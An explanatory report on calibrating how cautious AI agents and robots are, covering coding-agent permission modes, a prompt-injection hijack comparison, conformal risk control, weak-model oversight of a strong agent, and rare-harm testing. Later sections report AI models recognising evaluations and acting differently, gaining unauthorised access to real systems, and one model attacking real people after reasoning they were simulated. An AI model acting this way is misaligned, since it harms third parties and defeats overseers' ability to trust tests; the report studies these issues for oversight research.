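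### How OpenAI's scheme differs

The first control on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and how it can use the network. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works inside the sandbox without asking and asks before going beyond it. A stricter policy also requires it to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, and under another policy it never asks.

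*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model, added by OpenAI in April 2026, that can answer these requests in the user's place. OpenAI reports that sessions then stopped for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approved around 99% of the requests it received. That is higher than the 97% among Claude Code's human users, so an approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. OpenAI's documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer, whereas Anthropic made its classifier the default.

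The two companies also resolve conflicts between users and organisations differently. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Users can write their own policy for the reviewer, but the organisation's takes precedence, according to *Auto-review*, so a company doesn't have to work out whether a developer's exception has cancelled its rule. OpenAI applies this division to its own staff. The sample configuration in *Running Codex safely* makes the sandbox a requirement and turns on automatic review as an ordinary setting.

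Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two agents directly by trying to hijack them with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the models. Without permission checks, the success rates were 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review cut the success rate by about two-thirds, while auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review when Anthropic published the results.

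### Granting permissions task by task

An organisation can limit an agent's permissions before it starts a task, instead of judging each action. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a classifier that reads a task description and estimates which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. The system grants a permission if the classifier's confidence exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the system more cautious, as raising λ does.

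Noyan compared six settings on 100 office tasks from a fictional company. Two settings used the same confidence cut-off for every permission, and four required more confidence for riskier permissions. Residual risk here is the average weight of unneeded permissions granted per task, where a high-risk permission has a weight of 3 and a low-risk permission has a weight of 1. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a small model trained for this purpose, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model.

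| Cut-off for high / medium / low risk | RoBERTa: residual risk | RoBERTa: tasks fully equipped | Haiku: residual risk | Haiku: tasks fully equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 78% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 82% | 1.26 | 89% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |

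Some settings added risk with little or no benefit. Raising RoBERTa's cut-offs from 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 to 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 reduced the risk without leaving more tasks short of a permission they needed. Lowering Haiku's cut-offs to the loosest setting raised its risk from 1.26 to 2.88, but gave only one more task in a hundred all the permissions it needed.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. RoBERTa reached the required precision at its two strictest settings, but 27% and 21% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed. Those tasks would either fail or require a person's approval, so a stricter cut-off can bring back the frequent prompts that auto mode was meant to end.

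Noyan found more promise in changing the permissions themselves. Permission to read a database accounted for 34% of RoBERTa's residual risk at the 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 setting, because one label covered both harmless and confidential tables. He proposes splitting this permission by data sensitivity, so that an agent could read harmless tables without access to confidential ones.

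## Matching a setting to a measured failure rate

Noyan set his cut-offs first and measured the errors afterwards, and engineers usually work in the same order when they pick a decay rate or a penalty weight. In calibration, someone first chooses a target rate ε (epsilon), the long-run frequency of bad outcomes they will allow, and a procedure then searches for the setting that produces it.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a mismatch in the usual approach. The user has a goal, such as keeping the risk at 5%, but the algorithm requires an instruction, such as a penalty weight.

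### Adjusting λ after every action

Conformal decision theory is the method that Lekeufack and colleagues used to adjust the delivery robot's λ as it drove. It needs a family of decision rules, one for each value of λ. In the robot's case, each λ can lead the planner to a different path. After every action the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It then updates λ:

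λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − ε)

The step size η sets how strongly λ reacts to each outcome. Suppose η is 0.1 and the target failure rate ε is 0.05. A failure raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 19 safe steps undo one failure. If λ stays roughly level, the system must be failing about once every 20 steps, which is the 5% target.

The rule works without knowledge of how λ affects the failure rate. Lekeufack and colleagues showed this with a simulated factory robot that grabs items from a conveyor belt. At full speed the robot attempts about ten items per step and fumbles 20% of them. The failure rate falls in proportion to the speed, so meeting a 5% target requires running at a quarter of full speed. In 1,000 simulated runs, a controller given none of these figures did as well as one given the right speed in advance. At that speed the robot grasps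 about 4.75 items per step, compared with eight at full speed.

### Why the average approaches the target

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Every update adds η × (loss − ε) to λ, so the total change in λ over T steps is η times the total loss minus η × T × ε. Rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × T)

The average loss can stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. The proof that λ cannot rise forever relies on the assumption that the decision rules are "eventually safe". This means that there is a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is no higher than ε. The K steps give a robot time to brake or turn away.

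If K is 1, λ stops rising as soon as it reaches λ_safe, and it can overshoot by at most one step of size η. Putting that ceiling into the equation gives the finite-time bound:

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_safe − starting λ) / η + 1) / T

For larger K, K replaces the 1. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses.

With λ_safe = 1, a start at 0 and the same η and ε, the bound on the failure rate after 100 steps is 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16, or 16 failures. After 1,000 steps it is 0.061. A system that fails at every step until λ reaches 1 would come close to the 100-step bound. It would fail 11 times in a row at the start, then once every 20 steps, or 15 times in the first 100 steps. Overman and Bayati (2026) use a case of this kind in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* to prove that the start-up term, here 0.11, cannot shrink by more than a constant factor.

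A designer can reduce the early failures by starting at λ = 1, which lowers the bound after 100 steps to 0.06. The system then begins at its most cautious setting, and 100 safe steps lower λ only to 0.5. A larger step size also lowers the bound. With η = 1 and a starting λ of 0, the bound after 100 steps is 0.07, but a single failure raises λ by 0.95, almost from the boldest setting to the safest.

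### Meeting the target and still colliding

In the pedestrian test, the loss was the negative of the robot's distance to the nearest person. Even the least conservative robot, which ignored people altogether, met the target average distance of two metres.

| Planner | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ fixed at 0 | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| λ adjusted, η = 50 | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
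| λ adjusted, η = 100 | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No |
| λ adjusted, η = 500 | 3.99 m | 1.12 m | No |
| λ adjusted, η = 1,000 | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No |

The guarantee covers only the average, so it does not distinguish the robots that collided from those that didn't. It also does not ensure that λ will rise while a person is still approaching, which probably kept the robots with larger step sizes from colliding.

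The experiment gives better support for calibrating decisions instead of predictions. The comparison planner, which calibrated predictions, drew a zone of uncertainty around each pedestrian and enlarged the zones whenever a prediction failed, even if the pedestrian was too far away to affect the route. It took 25 to 27 seconds, longer than any of the robots that adjusted λ directly, and collided in all three runs.

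*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the same update to a barrier filter that relies on predictions of where pedestrians will walk. Here λ tightens the barrier condition. The loss measures how much looser the enforced condition was than the one based on people's true movements, and it is negative when the enforced condition was stricter. The table covers one scene and includes the number of video frames in which the robot was in collision.

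| Target | Average loss | Frames in collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 | 19.2 s |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 | 18.6 s |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 | 14.6 s |
| No adjustment | not reported | 14 | 13.9 s |

The average loss came within 0.014 of every target, but a lower loss did not consistently mean fewer collisions. A target of 0 led to four frames in collision, and the looser target of 0.2 led to none. Chance plays a large part in a single scene, but collisions can also have causes other than prediction errors. Huriot and Sibai ran the filter with perfect predictions and no adjustment, so its loss would have been zero throughout, and the robot still spent 13 frames in collision. They attribute these to the delay before the robot reached the speed that the filter had chosen. A loss that measures only prediction errors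 doesn't account for this delay, however well the software controls the loss.

### Several weak overseers and one strong agent

Overman and Bayati apply the update to AI agents in a method they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step the agent has several possible actions and scores each one for usefulness. One of them is the baseline, a fallback action such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A panel of overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models, also scores every action. The penalty for an action is

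sum over all overseers of |score of the action − score of the baseline|

The system takes the action that maximizes usefulness − λ × penalty. This method extends attainable utility preservation by using any kind of score in place of auxiliary goals, and by adjusting λ from experience instead of keeping it fixed.

Suppose an agent in a game rates lying to a guard at 8 and walking away, the baseline, at 5. Three overseers' scores for the lie differ from their scores for walking away by 4, 2 and 0, so the penalty is 6. The agent rates the lie 3 points higher, so it walks away once λ reaches 3 / 6 = 0.5. If the overseers barely noticed the lie and their scores differed by only 0.5 in total, the agent wouldn't walk away until λ reached 6.

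Weaker models can therefore restrain a stronger one even if they can't interpret its plan and would choose different actions for it. They only have to score a harmful action differently from the baseline. If they all give the two the same score, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop the action. The proof assumes that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, which excludes this case. As in attainable utility preservation, the penalty ignores the direction of the difference, so an action scored as more honest than the baseline gets the same penalty as one scored as less honest by the same amount.

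Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by deceiving, stealing or harming. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, checked for harm, dishonesty, unfairness, and violations of autonomy or trust. The loss was the number of ethical violations in the chosen action minus the number in the least harmful option. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

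| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The rates stayed close to the targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the rate exceeded the 5% target by 1.2 points, or about one extra violation in 100 steps, which is well within the bound so early in a run. The 15% target did not measurably reduce reward in that game, and Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play there often coincides with high-scoring play. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced reward by 21%.

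The test's design guaranteed that the method's assumptions held. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in each available option, and these counts determined both the baseline and the loss. The baseline therefore had zero loss by definition, and the system received immediate feedback on every violation. An agent working in a company has neither a guaranteed zero-loss baseline nor complete, immediate feedback. In a separate coding experiment, the actual rates of unwanted outcomes also tracked the targets, but the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without oversight.

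### Calibrating on past data

Instead of learning from failures in use, an engineer can calibrate λ beforehand on recorded cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the standard method. For losses between 0 and 1 and n past cases, the engineer picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the past cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Suppose a company has 999 harmful requests on file and wants its filter to miss at most 5% of such requests. It calculates how many the filter would have missed at each refusal threshold, and chooses the highest threshold with no more than 49 misses, because (49 + 1) / 1,000 is 5%. For a target of 0.1%, the filter would have to catch all 999. For anything lower, 999 cases are too few, and the method falls back on the most cautious setting. (The next section covers harms too rare to observe.)

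The guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The next harmful request is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being missed equals the share of all 1,000 that the filter misses. The added 1 in the formula accounts for the possibility that the filter misses the new request.

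Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a target of missing 10% of the polyp area on average. They randomly split the images into 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the rate exceeded 10% in many of the splits. This is consistent with the theorem because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guaranteed average is taken over the calibration data as well as the new case. Any one calibrated threshold can be somewhat too loose, even though the procedure meets the target on average over many uses.

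Random splitting also ensured that the test images resembled the calibration images. In real deployments, new cases may differ from the calibration data, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method for this reason. For example, people who want harmful answers change their wording once they learn what a filter blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for such changes, which adds up the differences between each past case's probability distribution and the new case's. If each difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, 999 past cases add almost 100 percentage points to the bound, which then guarantees nothing. When engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can reweight the old data to correct for it.

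The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. For example, the condition fails if a driverless car is so cautious that it blocks an ambulance and the loss includes such delays. One remedy is to assign each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is too pessimistic if great caution often does harm. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker condition, the stability of the calibration procedure, is enough.

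Calibrating on past data is also difficult because the engineer must know what would have happened at other settings. This is easy for a filter with stored scores but hard for a robot, since pedestrians would have moved differently if the robot had. Prinster and colleagues offer a partial solution for replacing an old, safe policy with a new one. They weight the old policy's results by the ratio of how often the new policy would take each action to how often the old one did. If the old policy took an action 10% of the time and the new one would take it 40% of the time, that action counts four times as much. They then cap this ratio and use calibration to find how high the cap can go within the user's risk tolerance. The method still needs a safe policy to start from, a definition of loss, and situations that stay the same.

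### Useless systems that meet the target

A system can meet its target failure rate by rarely acting. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, calibrate software that turns written instructions into vehicle controllers. A language model interprets each instruction several times, and the conservatism parameter is the number of different interpretations that the controller must satisfy. If the software can't build such a controller, it abstains, which counts as zero loss. The guarantee therefore limits wrong controllers as a share of all instructions. Software that abstains on 90% of instructions would meet a 5% target even if half of the controllers it issued were wrong. For this reason, Bayat and Jungers also measure how often the software issues a controller.

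The update that runs during use has a similar weakness. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a "trivial" rule for making predictions that never looks at the data. With a 5% target, the rule gives a range too wide to be wrong 95% of the time and a range so narrow that it is always wrong the other 5%, so its average error is exactly on target. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version of this rule as a baseline and calls its predictions "practically useless". An equivalent robot would stand still for 19 of every 20 steps and drive blindly for the other one. Conformal decision theory doesn't behave like this, but a robot that did would still satisfy its guarantee. As *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes, a correct long-run frequency does not ensure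 reliability at any particular time.

Controlling the average too tightly can make individual steps less reliable. A system with a risk of exactly 5% at each of 10,000 steps would fail about 500 times, but luck would typically move the total up or down by about 22. The example with η = 0.1 allows at most 11 failures above the expected number, however long the system runs. To stay within that limit, the update must make the system more cautious after bad luck and less cautious after good luck, even though its environment hasn't changed.

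Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this trade-off is unavoidable for prediction. If the permitted deviation in the total number of errors grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps, the rate at which chance deviations grow, the long-run guarantee adds no penalty in order of magnitude. Any tighter limit pushes the moment-to-moment risk away from the target. They propose calibrating on past data and overriding the result only when the running total nears its limit. This design may also suit decisions, which their proof doesn't cover.

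For some uses, the timing of errors matters more than their number. According to *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), a long-run guarantee can permit an error before anyone has the resources to correct it. Keeping the error count within its limit at every step avoids this but requires larger, less informative predictions.

### Failures that nobody records

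The update responds only to losses the system observes. Overman and Bayati show that late reports loosen the bound less over longer runs. If reports arrive up to 50 steps late, the bound is 50 percentage points higher after 100 steps but only half a point higher after 10,000. Random errors in the reports also average out over time.

If a monitor systematically misses half of all failures, the update will settle where the recorded rate is 5% and the true rate is 10%, and no one could detect the problem from the record of λ. This is a particular concern for chatbot companies, given how much the two judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit disagreed about harmful compliance.

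Sometimes a system gets feedback only when it holds back. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies predictors that learn the right answer only when they ask for it instead of predicting. A coding agent is often in this position. When it asks its user, it finds out whether the user approves of the action, but when it acts alone, the result may go unchecked. Counting each unchecked action as safe would lower λ, so the agent would ask less often and get less feedback. A company can avoid this by having people check a random sample of the unsupervised actions.

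### The target as an allowance

Because λ falls after each safe step, a system that has done no harm for a while acts less and less cautiously until it does some. If an engineer sets ε to 5%, the update pushes a lower failure rate up toward 5%, even though the engineer may think of 5% as a maximum.

Unused allowance can also accumulate. In the example with η = 0.1, a run of 1,000 safe steps from λ = 0 would take λ down to −5. The system could then fail 53 times in a row before λ climbed back to zero, and the average would still be about 5%. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, a negative λ also turns the penalty for actions that the overseers find unusual into a bonus. A designer can prevent both problems by not letting λ fall below zero. The upper bound on the average loss still holds, but the system can no longer accumulate allowance for later failures.

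Overman and Bayati's comparison of a calibrated penalty weight with a fixed one shows how a system can distribute its permitted failures across different conditions. An agent crosses a simulated landscape that is full of wildlife in summer and nearly empty in winter, and the loss is 1 for any step that harms a creature. Over long runs, the failure rates were almost the same (22.5% of steps with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the calibrated one), but the calibrated agent earned a higher reward, 70 compared with 62. In 70-step demonstrations, the calibrated agent did less total harm in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), because it had become less cautious and explored further.

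Overman and Bayati describe this as using the "violation budget" more efficiently and consider the extra winter harm the correct trade-off. In total, the calibrated agent's harm was slightly higher, at 116 compared with 107. The demonstrations show that the choice of method depends on the loss, which counted a step that harmed one creature the same as a step that harmed ten. Someone who cared about the number of creatures harmed would have chosen a different loss and might have preferred the fixed weight. Two short demonstrations can't show which method harms wildlife less in general.

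### The choices that calibration leaves open

Calibration gives a factual answer to the question of which setting produces a given failure rate, which most of the methods in earlier sections cannot do. Like a cost limit, a target rate is in units that outsiders can debate. The procedure now sets λ, but its inputs still depend on value judgements, so the people who used to argue about λ now have to argue about those inputs.

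The target ε is the most visible of these. The definition of loss matters at least as much, because a company can make its robots bolder without changing ε by not counting frightened pedestrians. The loss in the MACHIAVELLI test excluded any violation the player could not have avoided. That is reasonable in a game with no harmless options, but it is also a moral position, and a person harmed by an "unavoidable" action might dispute it.

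The guarantee can fail if the fallback action's own failure rate is above the target. Suppose a stationary robot still has trouble with pedestrians on 6% of steps, perhaps because they trip over it. With a target of 5%, λ would keep rising without bringing the average down to the target, and the robot would stand in the crowd indefinitely.

Choosing technical settings also involves value judgements. The step size determines how long the system stays cautious after an accident, and so does the time between steps, which engineers may choose for convenience. With a 5% target, 19 safe steps cancel the effect of one failure on λ. That takes less than two seconds if the robot updates λ ten times a second, but 19 deliveries if it updates once per delivery.

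Someone must also decide whose outcomes to average together. An operator that uses one λ for its whole fleet can offset failures in a crowded square with safe steps on empty suburban streets. The fleet would meet its 5% target even if robots in the square failed on 20% of their steps, provided those were a quarter of all steps and the rest had no failures. Setting λ separately for each district would hold the square to 5% as well, but would slow deliveries there.

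## Rare and severe harms

Calibrating the conservatism parameter requires observing failures. Such failures are tolerable when a factory robot drops an item, but not when a car kills a pedestrian or an AI agent erases a hospital's records.

Suppose an engineer sets the target rate ε to one in a million and uses the update rule with η = 0.1. If λ starts at 0 and the system is safe only at λ = 1, the guarantee allows up to 11 failures plus one for every million steps. A larger η or a higher starting λ reduces the 11 but can't rule out the first failure, because λ rises only after a failure and otherwise drifts down.

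### The rule of three

The usual alternative is to fix the setting, test it many times and see whether anything fails. Suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one outcome tells nothing about the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

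(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be anywhere below it. Overman and Bayati tested their agent and overseer 50 times in a world with lava patches, and the pair could still have had a failure rate of about 6%.

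A tester needs three million trials without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in a million trials. A single robot running one trial a minute would take 5.7 years to complete them, working nonstop. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

A seemingly strict limit on the failure rate may still permit many failures once a product is widely used. Even after three million trials without a failure, a thousand failures in a billion uses would be consistent with the test results.

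The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

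Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often a model breaks in when it has the opportunity, because nobody has counted the opportunities. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, and including such transcripts lowers the rate without making the model safer.

### Road deaths and robotaxi mileage

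In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US death rate on the roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

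Fleets have since grown. By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years.

Waymo's safety update of June 2026 compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over 220 million miles, counting crashes regardless of fault. Alvarez gives the number of crashes avoided. Dividing that number by the percentage reduction gives the approximate counts in the last two columns.

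| Crashes involving | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| An airbag deployment | 82% | 306 | 373 | 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | 862 | 155 |

Even the top row is strong evidence. It includes only three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact. In September, Waymo extended its comparison to 270 million miles and estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes. It reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

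At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely count as evidence of an improvement. Waymo's record includes at least one death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco killed one person by hitting a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. If that were the only death, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The crash was plainly not the Waymo's fault, but excluding it would require judging fault in every crash in the human figures too.

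Waymo's cars in the comparison also drove only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the results don't carry over to a snowy country road. The miles aren't fully independent either, because the cars share software. A fault in an update could affect every car on the same morning, much as the San Francisco power cut did, and nobody could have predicted it from millions of uneventful miles driven before the update.

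These figures are hard to use for choosing λ because they cover a whole fleet over several years and many versions of its software. Suppose Waymo made its cars less cautious and every kind of crash doubled. At four million miles a week, it would see about 56 injury crashes in ten weeks instead of 28, an increase it would easily notice. Serious crashes would rise from about three a year to six, which could easily be chance. A company can therefore judge a setting by its effect on minor injuries within a few months, but judging it by deaths would take so long that the software would probably have changed many times.

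Engineers can use minor injuries to predict deaths only if the ratio between them stays fixed when the setting changes. A less conservative setting in a car might cause more high-speed collisions but fewer rear-end bumps, because the car no longer brakes without warning.

### Computing a bound from a model

Another approach is to calculate the probability of failure from a model of the machine and the random disturbances acting on it. Harold Kushner developed bounds on this probability in the 1960s, and control engineers now apply them to barrier functions.

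Let h be a barrier function with a maximum value M, which it reaches in the safest states. Noise can push h down faster than any filter allows, so the engineer asks for something weaker than before: averaged over the noise, h must fall no faster than k·h. If that holds everywhere in the safe set, and h starts at h₀, then

chance of leaving the safe set within T seconds ≤ 1 − (h₀/M) × e^(−kT)

The proof uses the quantity M − h × e^(−k × time remaining). It is never negative, it never rises on average, and it exceeds M as soon as h drops below zero. A gambler in a fair game who starts with £20 and can't go into debt has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching £100. By the same argument, this quantity reaches M with probability at most its starting value divided by M, and this gives the bound above.

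A larger decay rate k gives a weaker bound on the probability of harm. For a machine that starts in the safest state, k = 0.5 guarantees only that the probability of harm within ten seconds is at most 99.3%, which is useless. Lowering k to 0.001 reduces the bound to 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires a k of 0.0000001. An engineer can't simply choose a k that small, because h is already at its maximum, M, in the safest state, and noise can only lower it. If gusts reduce the average h by 0.1% of M in the first second, k can't be much below 0.001, however good the controller is.

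The true risk may be far below this bound, which uses only the average of h. Sharper bounds also use the spread and shape of the noise, and they depend heavily on getting these right. For example, a drone might hover 50 centimetres from a wall while gusts displace it by random amounts with a standard deviation of ten centimetres. If the displacements follow the normal distribution, about one gust in 3.5 million carries the drone into the wall. Under a distribution with the same standard deviation but more extreme values (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), about one in 620 does. If the engineer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the best available guarantee is that the probability is at most one in 26.

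A few hundred wind readings might not distinguish the first two cases, because the difference that matters is in gusts too rare to appear in so small a sample. Checking the tail directly takes roughly as many readings as the rule of three requires, but an anemometer can collect millions of them without causing crashes or endangering anyone. Physics sometimes sets a limit too, such as the maximum force a motor can exert.

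Noise is also correlated over time. Gusts come in clusters, and a camera blinded by low sun stays blinded for minutes. The average condition has to hold after every possible history, including five bad gusts in a row. A model that treats each gust as independent will understate the danger.

### When tests stop resembling use

Both methods assume that conditions in use will match those in the test or the model. If 1% of three million clean trials took place in the rain, only those 30,000 provide evidence about rain, and the bound for rain is one in 10,000.

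People also adapt to how conservative a system is. Pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always gives way may step in front of it without looking, so a collision rate measured in its first month may not hold a year later. Attackers adapt deliberately, rewording their requests to get past a filter.

AI models can recognise a test, which is a problem that cars and drones don't pose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

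Suppose a model behaves well whenever it considers this possibility, but doesn't consider it in 400 of 10,000 tests. If no test finds a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't consider the possibility is 0.75%, because only those 400 tests are relevant. Using all 10,000 would wrongly give 0.03%.

That is a pessimistic reading of the 96%. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. It may also have the same thought during real work, which would make the tests more representative. There is little evidence on how far the thought changes behaviour, which is what matters here. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's own audit, which looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. The audit found them in 43%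 of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rate.

The opposite mistake is also possible. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.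 Discarding such cases would remove some of the few failures available to count.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

In one part of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic had to judge the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment without a measured rate. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low" as of July. Its previous report had rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

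Anthropic's argument combines several probabilities, each stated in words. It says its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It considers undiscovered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its alignment tests. If such misalignment did exist, it says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

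METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

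The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. If a method would return "low" nine times in ten even when the risk was high, a "low" result should barely change anyone's mind. METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment.

For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

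Limited capability is also only a temporary reason to approve a permission mode, so a mode approved because the July models could not do much damage needs a new argument for their successors. On 5 November METR published a second review of the section on AI systems that automate AI research, based on much more of Anthropic's private data than the first. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

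### Describing a setting without a failure rate

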